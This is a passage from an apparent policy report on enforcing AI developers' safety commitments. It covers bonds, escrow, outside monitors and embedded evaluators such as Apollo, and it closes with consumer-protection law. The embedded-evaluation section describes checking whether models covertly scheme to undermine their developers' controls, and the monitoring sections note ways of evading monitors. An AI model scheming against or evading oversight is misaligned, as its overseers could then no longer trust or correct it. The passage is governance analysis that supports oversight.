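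Suppose Larkfield gives notice on 1 November of a run that will start on 1 December. Halden sees that Tidewell's confirmation covers only eight of the nine systems that will hold the weights, and objects on 10 November. The arbitrator must rule by 24 November, and if the ninth system is still unchecked, the run cannot start.

Halden cannot stop Larkfield from lawfully changing the commitment. The power to change it stays with Ostler and the shareholders, so the two charities do not have a veto over every correction. A charity could still cause delay with weak objections, so the founders limit each one to a single objection per run unless new facts emerge.

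The notice requirement is the weakest part because Larkfield itself has to give the notice. If managers started a large run in secret, or described it as two smaller ones, neither charity would know to object until an employee spoke up.

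## Escrow, bonds and irrevocable grants

If Larkfield's managers hide a training run and an employee reports it, the arbitrator can stop the run but cannot award damages, so the managers would lose little by trying. The founders could change this by giving something up in advance, which companies can do in three main ways.

| Device | How it works | Example outside AI | Use by AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
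| Escrow | A neutral holder keeps an asset and must release it when stated conditions are met | A software supplier leaves its code with an agent in case it goes bankrupt | No known case that backs a safety commitment |
| Bond | The company loses money or another asset if it breaks its word | A builder forfeits a sum if it abandons the job | No known case that backs a safety commitment |
| Irrevocable grant | The company gives others a right that it cannot take back | Open-source software licences | Several developers have released model weights under open licences; OpenAI has a conditional patent pledge |

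A bond works best with an escrow, because a company that still has the money can refuse to pay.

### How source-code escrow works

A company that buys software usually gets a version that its computers can run but its programmers cannot easily repair. An escrow agent keeps a copy of the source code, the text that the supplier's programmers wrote, so that the company can get it and repair the software if the supplier fails.

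1. Deposit: under Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template*, the supplier must hand over a complete copy within 20 business days, and another after each new release.
2. Verification: the agent may only check that the files match a list. Traverse Legal's *What Is a Software Escrow Agreement and Why It Safeguards Business Continuity* recommends that for critical systems the agent also build the program and test that it works.
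3. Release: the parties can choose any condition that the agent can check independently, according to Codekeeper's *The Ultimate Guide to Software and Source Code Escrow* (2022). Most choose bankruptcy or a failure to carry on business.
4. Disputes: customers want the agent to release the code on their word alone, while suppliers want to consent first or go to arbitration, as Vaquill's *Source code escrow* explains.

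In *Source code escrow*, Virginia's technology agency, VITA, advises public buyers to insist on clear conditions. It also notes that American bankruptcy law lets a customer enforce an escrow that accompanies a licence of intellectual property. A cash deposit that backs a safety promise comes with no such licence, so the drafters would need another way to keep it from the company's creditors.

An AI developer would also have more trouble with the release condition. An escrow agent can look up a bankruptcy in court records, but it can't tell whether a data centre meets RAND's Security Level 4. Somebody else would have to decide that before the agent acted.

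### What an AI developer could deposit

| Asset | What the holder does after a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Pays it to a named recipient | A fixed sum matters less as the company grows |
| Shares | Transfers them to a named recipient | If the company issues new ones, all its shareholders bear the loss, not just the managers who broke the promise |
| Evaluation records | Publishes them or gives them to a regulator | Some contain dangerous details |
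| AI chips | Cuts off the company's access | The company may have other chips |
| Model weights | Gives them to another custodian or the public | The deposit creates another copy to steal |

Evaluation records may be the easiest material to start putting in escrow. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had settled on its interpretation of the rule before or after it saw the test results. Sealed, dated copies of the interpretation and the results, held by an escrow agent, could have shown which came first without exposing anything else.

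Chips can make a better deposit than money. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could deposit money abroad, but the holder would eventually have to return it, and a country that planned to break its word could wait until then. They suggest that the United States instead keep many of its AI chips in a place it doesn't control and use them remotely. The chips could stay there indefinitely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. A developer could similarly rent space from a neutral data-centre operator and instruct it to disconnect the developer if it broke its commitment. Patell and Guest call their idea speculative and warn that a powerful enough country might take its deposit back by force. A company would be more likely to go to court.

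The chips themselves might replace the holder. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that an owner could lock to a set of rules for a fixed time. The owner could not undo the lock, and the devices could prove to others that it was in place. An owner could promise to renew each lock well before it expired, so that a missed renewal would give others early warning. The technology could take several years to develop, according to one estimate that Patell and Guest cite.

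Model weights are the worst thing to deposit. A thief could steal them from the agent as well as the developer, then strip out the model's refusal training. Thorough verification adds to the risk, because the agent has to run the model to confirm that it works. A deposit would also be in tension with the White House pledge to limit weight access to people whose jobs require it. Wang and colleagues treat that pledge as a duty specific to weights, separate from any controls on data and code. If the agent published a dangerous model's weights after a breach, the public would bear the harm. The one good use of such a deposit may be to ensure that if a developer collapses, its weights go to a secure custodian rather than the highest bidder.

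### Rights that a company cannot take back

An irrevocable grant suits a promise to share something. In October 2020 the vaccine maker Moderna announced that "while the pandemic continues" it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against companies making vaccines for the disease. In March 2022, more than a year before the World Health Organization ended the emergency in May 2023, Moderna limited this promise to vaccines for 92 low- and middle-income countries. It sued Pfizer and BioNTech later in 2022.

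Pfizer and BioNTech argued that the pledge protected them until then. In *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* (2024), Mr Justice Richards of the High Court of England and Wales decided that it had protected them only until March 2022. Moderna had consented to the use of its patents, but it could withdraw that consent without notice because there was no contract. Its announcement ended with the standard paragraph about forward-looking statements that American listed companies attach to press releases, which described its statements as "neither promises nor guarantees". Pfizer and BioNTech also accepted that they had not relied on the pledge, since they were already developing their vaccine when Moderna announced the pledge.

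The law professor Jorge Contreras thinks the judge gave the paragraph far too much weight. In *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate* (2024), he points out that companies use it to protect themselves from disappointed shareholders, and that it almost certainly had nothing to do with what Moderna meant to pledge. Pfizer and BioNTech still lost 14 months of protection because of it. They may have to pay for that period, because the Court of Appeal upheld one of the patents in August 2025 (Goodwin, *UK Court of Appeal Upholds Moderna mRNA Patent Against Pfizer/BioNTech*, 2025). A listed AI developer that put the same paragraph under a safety announcement might undo its own promise in the same way.

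Moderna's rivals might have done better if they had changed their plans because of the pledge. *Patent Pledges* (2015), an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, argues that courts should enforce any pledge others are likely to rely on, and that a state should keep a public register of such pledges.

In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI pledges to use its patents only defensively, as long as the other party does not bring or support claims against it or "engage in activities that harm us or our users". OpenAI could read "harm" to include competing with it. Crouch (2024) compared the pledge with one that Elon Musk made for Tesla in 2014 and thought it might prove more publicity than commitment. Lenarczyk and Aboy (2025) add in *OpenAI's patent pledge* that OpenAI did not say how long the pledge would last, which makes it harder for others to rely on. The pledge also does not cover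 OpenAI's most valuable secrets. Shubha Ghosh notes in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI's Recent Patent Pledge* that copyright and trade-secret law protect the code behind ChatGPT.

Open licences are much firmer commitments. OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025 under Apache 2.0, which grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence. Even if a court let OpenAI cancel the licence, the company could not recall copies people had already downloaded. This makes open release one of the most binding commitments an AI developer can make, and a mistaken release especially dangerous.

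#### HashiCorp's change of licence

A licence binds the company only for what it has already released. HashiCorp had long published Terraform, a popular tool for setting up computer systems, under an open-source licence, the Mozilla Public License. On 10 August 2023 it announced that all future releases of Terraform and several other products would come under the Business Source License (HashiCorp, 2023). The new terms, quoted in BMann Consulting's *Business Source License*, forbid customers from using the software to offer a hosted service that competes with HashiCorp's. Each release returns to the Mozilla licence four years after publication.

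HashiCorp couldn't change the terms of the old versions, and its licensing page later listed the last release of specific products under the Mozilla licence. Other companies developed the old Terraform code into a rival called OpenTofu. The Linux Foundation accepted the project 41 days after the announcement, and by January 2024 users could replace Terraform with it, according to Voss in *The Terms You Did Not Sign*.

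The old licence left HashiCorp's users with a way out, even though HashiCorp had not consulted them. Users of an open-weight model would have a much worse one, because turning an old model into a new frontier model would take a huge training run, whereas programmers can keep improving old software. A developer that promised to keep its research open could release one model irrevocably and keep the next one closed, leaving its users with a model that would soon be out of date.

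A company could fix this by granting rights to work that doesn't exist yet. For example, it could sign a contract giving a university a permanent licence to every safety test the company develops over the next ten years. A promise not to do something is harder to turn into a grant, because the company has nothing to hand over. Larkfield's promise not to start a run therefore needs a bond.

### How large a bond must be

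Suppose a company expects to gain G by breaking its commitment. It has posted a bond of B, and p is the chance that it would actually lose the bond. On average, breaking the commitment is worth G − pB, so the bond deters a breach when:

pB > G, or B > G/p

If a company would gain $1 billion by breaking a commitment and has a 50 per cent chance of losing its bond, the bond must exceed $2 billion to deter the breach. It must exceed about $1.1 billion at a 90 per cent chance and $10 billion at a 10 per cent chance. A 50 per cent chance is not very pessimistic, because someone has to notice the breach, prove it, and get the holder to pay. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of success, all three succeed only about 51 per cent of the time.

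This assumes that the company keeps its gain even when it is caught. If an arbitrator stops the run early enough to wipe out the gain, breaking the commitment is worth (1 − p)G − pB. With the same figures, a bond of just over $1 billion would be enough.

#### Fines and revenue

California's fine for breaking a published framework is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That is about $184 million a day, so the largest fine for one violation equals less than eight minutes of revenue.

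The comparison exaggerates what Anthropic could gain from a breach. Revenue isn't profit, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO* reports that, according to people familiar with the figures who spoke to Bloomberg, a little over 40 per cent of revenue remained after the cost of computing power and other infrastructure. The revenue also came from models already on sale, which Anthropic could keep selling while it held back the next one. If waiting 60 days for a security check cost it a tenth of its revenue over that time, it would lose about $1.1 billion in sales but only some $440 million after infrastructure costs, which is still 440 times the fine.

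For a company near the frontier, though, the main gain from breaking a promise may be a better future position. Before Anthropic went public, some investors thought a fair valuation was $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, according to Business Standard. If breaking a promise raised the value of a $1.8 trillion company by just 1 per cent, the company would gain $18 billion. With a 50 per cent chance of forfeiture, the bond would have to exceed $36 billion to outweigh that gain.

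#### When a company can afford to lose

Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, according to TheZvi, so a $2 billion bond would have tied up about 1.5 per cent of it. The company could easily afford to post such a bond and to forfeit it. Managers might come to see forfeiting the bond as the price of a training run, and consider the matter settled once they had paid. The terms should therefore require the company to stop the run even after it forfeits the bond, and to post a new one before it starts another run.

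A fixed sum also matters less as a company grows. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, so a bond worth 12 days of revenue in 2025 would have been worth about one day in 2026. Patell and Guest point out that a deposit that looks enormous today might likewise be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made much richer. A bond can keep pace if it is tied to revenue or if the company posts shares. But no bond is likely to deter a company that believes its next model will decide the AI race.

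### Who decides, and who gets the money

Whoever declares a breach should not profit from it, because they might be tempted to declare one without cause, as Williamson warned in his example of kings and hostages. The recipient of the forfeited funds should therefore have no say in the ruling, and people who bring complaints should be reimbursed only for their costs.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) compares ways to trigger payment under a different device, the catastrophe bond. A developer would pay a yearly fee to investors, who would put up money to cover the damage from an AI disaster. The investors would lose that money, not the developer, so this is closer to insurance than to a forfeited bond. The developer's incentive to be careful would come from the fee, which would depend on an independent safety rating. Five developers paying about $10 million a year each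 could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million.

The proposal compares three triggers for payment. A court ruling is accurate but slow. A measurable event is quick to establish, but the drafters may choose the wrong one. Using total losses across the industry would avoid arguments over which company was to blame, but careful companies would share the cost with careless ones. A mixed design would move money into escrow as soon as the measurable event occurred and pay it out once a court had confirmed liability. This design would also suit a safety bond, since a run without a published security confirmation is easy to prove once someone has found it.

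American courts' refusal to enforce penalties is a bigger obstacle, because Larkfield could break its commitment and then sue on that ground to get its bond back. The founders could weaken that argument by giving the money away at the start, to a trust that must return it if Larkfield keeps its word. After a breach, Larkfield would then have failed to earn a refund rather than paid a penalty. A judge might still treat the arrangement as a penalty, and nobody appears to have tested such a scheme for an AI commitment.

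### Larkfield's forfeiture clause

The founders estimate that starting a run without the security check would gain Larkfield about $1 billion. They put the chance of losing the bond at 50 per cent and add a margin to the resulting $2 billion. They choose a fictional trust company, Merrow, to hold the money, and add this to their agreement with the Ostler Foundation:

> Larkfield will transfer $2.5 billion to Merrow, which will hold it in short-term government bonds and pay Larkfield the interest. If the arbitrator rules that Larkfield has started, continued or concealed a training run in breach of Schedule A, Merrow will pay the whole sum to the United States Treasury. Larkfield must still stop the run, and may not start another of more than 10²⁷ operations until it has replaced the money. Each January, if Larkfield's revenue for the previous quarter exceeds the sum, Larkfield will add the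 difference. Merrow will return the money two years after Schedule A lawfully ends. Reducing the sum counts as weakening Schedule A.

Larkfield would have to add $1.5 billion if its quarterly revenue reached $4 billion. The two-year wait leaves time to discover a run hidden in the commitment's last months. The Treasury has no role in the ruling and is so large that the money would hardly matter to it. Ostler and the Halden Centre, which can bring complaints, gain nothing from a forfeiture.

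The weak point is the founders' guess of a 50 per cent chance of losing the bond. If Larkfield trained a model in a rented data centre that neither charity knew about, the chance might be only 5 per cent. The $2.5 billion bond would then deter only breaches worth less than $125 million, and deterring a gain of $1 billion would take a bond of more than $20 billion. Paying somebody to watch the data centres would be much cheaper.

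## Pairing a commitment with outside monitors

If outside monitors watched the data centres and raised Larkfield's chance of losing its bond for a breach from 5 to 80 per cent, the bond would deter breaches worth up to $2 billion. But monitoring helps only if the monitors can see what matters and can tell someone who will act.

### What a monitoring agreement must settle

A company that lets monitors in can still control how much they learn, and it can do so through any of eight terms.

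| Term | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One model that the company picks | Everything the commitment covers |
| Access | A login to the finished model | Code, records, internal messages and any employee |
| Selection | The company approves each person | An outsider chooses, and the company can object only on security grounds |
| Payment | A contract that the company renews each year | A fund that the company pays into but does not control |
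| Publication | Once the company approves the text | By a fixed date, whatever the findings |
| Redaction | Anything that is not already public | Named categories only, with a full copy for someone who can act on it |
| Duration | A few days before a launch | Years, with visits at any time |
| Bad finding | A letter to management | The company stops until it has fixed the problem |

Companies have good reasons for some of the weak versions. A monitor with access to every system could leak information from any of them, which could undermine a promise like Larkfield's to protect its weights. A company can reduce this risk by having monitors work on its premises and its own computers, which is only a small burden on the monitors.

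One weak term in a monitoring arrangement can undermine the others. METR had unusually good access inside Anthropic in autumn 2026 but could publish little of its evidence. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI were short of time. They spent six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

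### From a quick test to a desk in the office

The lightest arrangement in common use is a test before release. The developer briefly gives outsiders a nearly finished model to test for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out the usual terms. Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI offers to pay them regardless of what they find, though some decline the money. OpenAI reviews and approves anything they publish, to check that it is accurate and reveals nothing confidential. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI released, confidential information includes the terms of the contract, so a tester would need permission even to tell readers what it had agreed to. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) warned readers that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

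A test also covers only the version the testers saw. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in the safeguards of its GPT-5.5 model before launch, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, could not properly check the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

Under other arrangements, outsiders examine the company as well as its models. Anthropic's yearly outside review covers only procedure. Homewood and colleagues, in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), propose that an outsider assess whether a developer is complying with its whole framework. If the framework requires a good test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons, a reviewer of procedure could stop after finding that the test took place and the right person signed the form, while a reviewer of compliance should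 also ask whether the test was good enough. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that such reviews cost money, create security risks and can damage a company's reputation. They offer minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive options for each choice, such as who conducts the review and what the public learns.

These differences make it hard to know how much to trust a company that says it has had an audit. AVERI, an institute that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, wants to grade audits. Its founding paper defined four AI Assurance Levels, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The lowest is an audit of limited length, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. A customer or legislator could then ask for a particular level, much as Larkfield's founders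 asked for a particular level of security.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. In principle this is the best position for checking a commitment, because the evaluator can come across things that nobody thought to show an outsider.

### The pledges of September 2026

In a 12 September 2026 essay that mainly argued for slowing AI development, Amodei proposed that developers give outside teams "employee-like access" to check whether they were following their safety practices and keeping their commitments (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Anthropic committed to giving this access, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

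Six days later, Anthropic announced its first partner: Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Faculty would test Anthropic's models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promised access "comparable to an employee's", including watching models in training and speaking directly to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of work. Anthropic admitted that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

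Anthropic's partnership with Accenture is not exclusive, and Anthropic said it would name other evaluators "in the coming weeks", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic was already talking to METR, which published a report on the company in November.

### Apollo's six people at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. One is Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims:

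- Training did not reward models for undermining their developers' controls.
- Strong tests do not provoke models into doing so.
- Models have not tried it while OpenAI's own staff were using them.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims. It posted the conditions online, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions and list the questions it could not assess.

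The rule on conversations is more restrictive. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in October. Apollo could look for a gap in the system's records and publish what it found. If it had no access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The rule protects OpenAI from office gossip, but it also lets the company keep an employee's evidence out of the report when Apollo can't establish it independently.

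OpenAI can also limit what Apollo sees. Access covers only the agreed claims, particular models and set periods, and OpenAI may withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the Apollo team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wanted to report a problem quietly would therefore have little reason to go to Apollo.

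### The other three agreements

OpenAI negotiated different terms with each organisation.

| Assessor | Task | Access and time | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage that trains models by rewarding good results | Versions of the model from that run, with its records; METR sets its own priorities within agreed limits | Not set out in OpenAI's summary |
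| Transluce | Judge whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are any good | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, selected tests and many records | A public report, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models in training | Its researchers use their own software inside OpenAI | Mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published the fullest account of its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce says it takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing and supplies the office space. It can ask for more access as it goes, and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. But it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders have the least chance to examine.

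Transluce's agreement also has the best arrangement for sharing the full findings. An unredacted copy goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes there too. That committee can halt a release under OpenAI's agreement with California, so a bad finding would reach people with the power to act on it even if the public never read it.

### Is this employee-like access?

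Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, NPR reported. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Her group also thought the limits might keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Before it signed, Apollo had made a similar argument in general terms. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that evaluators need persistent, deep access to verify the four claims, and four months is not very long.

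Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, until the company fired him and two other safety employees. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. Korbak may be bitter about his dismissal, but he also knew what the earlier investigators had needed. Mother Jones pointed out a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, so it is not neutral either.

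OpenAI answered that nobody has set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees outside the approved list. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI presented the agreements as a beginning. They also supported its commitments under the White House accord, according to a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September, which was much stronger than the accord. He was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen good evaluators, but thought it had clearly not done what Altman promised.

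As of December 2026, OpenAI's new testing terms are better than its older contracts because assessors can describe their own conditions and Apollo can publish unfavorable findings. They are still very restrictive compared with the ordinary working conditions of an employee, who can message a colleague without asking a lawyer first. OpenAI can still say that it hasn't finished carrying out its pledge, and Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027. There would be less to argue about if the pledge had listed the systems evaluators would see and the date by which they would see them.

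### Who else pays the monitor

On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what makes an evaluator independent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's minimum conditions, which are that a frontier developer should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment that depends on its findings.

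Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. Anthropic (2025) had announced in December 2025 that the two companies were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use Claude. Accenture earns money by helping companies adopt AI, so a report that frightened them away from Claude would hurt its sales. Faculty's staff would know this, even if they are honest.

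The other evaluators have smaller problems. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors, though METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's new role looks a lot like contract work. Since Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, it is closer to a supplier than a monitor.

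Financial auditors have faced similar conflicts of interest. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts that Andersen had not made it disclose properly. In 2002, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also gave independent directors the choice of auditor, required the lead audit partner to rotate after five years and set up a regulator to inspect auditors.

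An AI developer could copy most of these rules in a contract. OpenAI's protocols already cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The accounting standards, which auditors use to decide what counts as a debt, are harder to copy. An evaluator judging whether a model is "aligned" has no comparable standard to cite when the client disagrees.

Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now because it considers the work urgent, but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Pooled funding would prevent any single developer from punishing an evaluator by cancelling its contract. Elon Musk has suggested that rival companies test each other's models. Rivals would not go easy on each other, but each would have a motive to exaggerate the other's flaws, and no developer would willingly show a rival its training code.

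### What happens after a bad finding

Bank examiners resemble embedded evaluators more closely than auditors do. American regulators assign full-time teams of examiners to the largest banks, and the examiners can legally see any record they ask for. The banks cannot choose or dismiss their examiners. Even so, a review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2009 found that its staff were too deferential to the banks they supervised. Embedded evaluators who spend years at one company may likewise come to share its staff's views, which is a reason to rotate them.

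When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but did not make it fix them quickly enough. They also had to keep their findings confidential, so depositors could not react to them.

If a company can ignore an examiner with legal powers, it can more easily ignore an evaluator who has only a contract. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that without other tools, outside testers cannot change what companies do. The tools she listed included channels for reporting a failed check to people outside the company and a duty to fix what the testers find. OpenAI's published terms do not oblige it to stop anything because an assessor objects.

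Legislators could create such a duty. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. California legislators have proposed regulating the evaluators. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and would let the public report their misconduct. SB 813 would have let the state's Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from injury lawsuits. That protection would have encouraged companies to seek certification, but the private bodies would have had a reason to be lenient, because developers would probably prefer the easiest one. Neither bill, in that form, required developers to admit an auditor.

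### Larkfield's monitoring clause

Larkfield already has an assessor, Tidewell, which checks security before a run that Larkfield has announced. The founders now need someone to look for runs that Larkfield has not announced. They choose Pellworth, a fictional audit firm, and add this to their agreement with the Ostler Foundation:

> Ostler will appoint Pellworth to monitor this commitment for three years, and only Ostler may replace it. Pellworth may not own shares in Larkfield or do other work for it. Larkfield will show Pellworth its records of every chip that it owns or rents, the power they use, and every training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. Pellworth may visit any site and speak to any employee in private. Larkfield will pay the fees into an account at Merrow that only Ostler can draw on, and only for monitoring. Pellworth will publish a report every six months. Larkfield may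 ask the arbitrator to remove trade secrets or details that would help a thief, but not a conclusion, and both charities will receive the full text. If Pellworth finds a run that breaks Schedule A, or if Larkfield denies it access for three days, Pellworth will tell both charities within 24 hours. Larkfield will then stop every run of more than 10²⁷ operations until the arbitrator rules.

Pellworth doesn't have to understand AI models very well, because a run of that size is difficult to hide. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a 100-day run of 10²⁷ operations needs about 116,000 chips, which would draw well over 100 megawatts of power. An accountant could notice the invoices for renting the chips. Pellworth also sees runs above 10²⁶ operations, so it can tell whether Larkfield has split a large run into two smaller ones.

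Suppose Pellworth finds in May that Larkfield is paying for 120,000 chips in a data centre that appears in none of its training records. Pellworth asks to visit, and a manager tells it to come back in June. Three days later Pellworth informs the charities, and every large training run stops. Under OpenAI's terms with Apollo, by contrast, OpenAI could decline a request and Apollo could say so in its report.

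The pause gives Pellworth considerable power, and a careless monitor could stop a legitimate run over a lost key card. The founders accept this because the arbitrator must rule within 14 days. They worry more that managers could rent chips through a company that Larkfield doesn't appear to control and keep the invoices out of Larkfield's books. Pellworth would then probably find nothing unless an employee told it. But those managers would have to falsify Larkfield's accounts, which is a crime, as well as break its promise.

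## Consumer protection and securities law as enforcers of public promises

Managers who falsify accounts can go to prison, partly because investors and lenders rely on those accounts. American law also punishes some false public statements about a company's products or safety, even without a contract. A regulator or shareholder might therefore be able to take action over a safety promise even if the promise itself gives nobody a right to enforce it. But these laws punish deception, and a company can drop a promise without deceiving anyone.

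### The Federal Trade Commission's test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main consumer protection agency of the US government. It can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In a 1983 policy statement, it set out what it must show to prove deception:

- Claim: the company said something, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead people.
- Reasonable consumer: the claim would mislead a customer who was behaving sensibly in the circumstances.
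- Materiality: the claim was likely to affect people's decisions about the product, such as whether to buy it. The Commission presumes that explicit claims are material, and usually treats claims about safety as material too.

Suppose a manufacturer advertises that its kettles switch off within five seconds of boiling, but they take 40. The advertisement is deceptive even if the manufacturer believed it and nobody has complained, because the Federal Trade Commission doesn't have to prove intent or actual harm. Calling the kettles the finest in the world would be puffery, a statement too vague or promotional for a court to treat as a promise or a fact.

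### How privacy promises became duties

In the 1990s, few American laws governed how websites handled their visitors' personal data, but many companies published privacy policies anyway. The Federal Trade Commission began to treat those policies as claims that could be false.

Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, had promised not to sell, rent or lend customers' details without their consent. In April 2003 it began renting them to marketers, including the age ranges and sex of customers' children. In June it rewrote the policy to allow this and applied the new text to people who had signed up under the old one. The Federal Trade Commission said in 2004 that breaking the promise by renting the data was deceptive, and that applying the new policy to data Gateway already held was unfair. Gateway agreed to ask for consent before applying a new policy to existing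 data again, and to hand over the $4,608 it had earned from renting the data.

Facebook faced a similar complaint after it changed its site in 2009 and made public some information that users had marked as private. Under a settlement that became final in 2012, Facebook had to get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings and accept outside audits for 20 years. The Commission later concluded that the company had broken this order, partly by letting apps collect data about users' friends. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify every quarter that the company was complying.

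The two cases show how the Commission's penalties can escalate. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order, and breaking the order can be very expensive. A developer that misled people about its safety policy might therefore pay little the first time.

### What the AI cases have punished

Since 2024 the Commission has brought a series of cases over false claims about AI.

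| Company | Claim | What the Commission alleged |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Its "robot lawyer" could do a human lawyer's work | The company never tested whether it could |
| Evolv | Its AI scanners would keep weapons out of schools | They missed a knife that a student then used in a stabbing |
| Workado | Its software recognised AI-written text with 98 per cent accuracy | It was right 53 per cent of the time on general text |

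In each case, the company had exaggerated what its product could do for its customers. The Commission has not punished any developer for breaking a promise about how it would train, secure or release a frontier model.

The Commission can also reverse its decisions in AI cases. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, it cancelled the resulting order, citing the Trump administration's plan to remove obstacles to AI.

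### Would a safety pledge meet the test?

Anthropic (2026) keeps a page about how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. Saying that a company is meeting a commitment is a clear claim that can be wrong, but it is very hard to prove that a company is not working towards one.

A promise about the future is harder to call false than a statement about the present, unless the company never meant to keep it. Anthropic seems to have been open about withdrawing its promise to pause, so it probably deceived nobody. A company that quietly reinterprets a promise faces more legal risk, because customers may still believe the old meaning.

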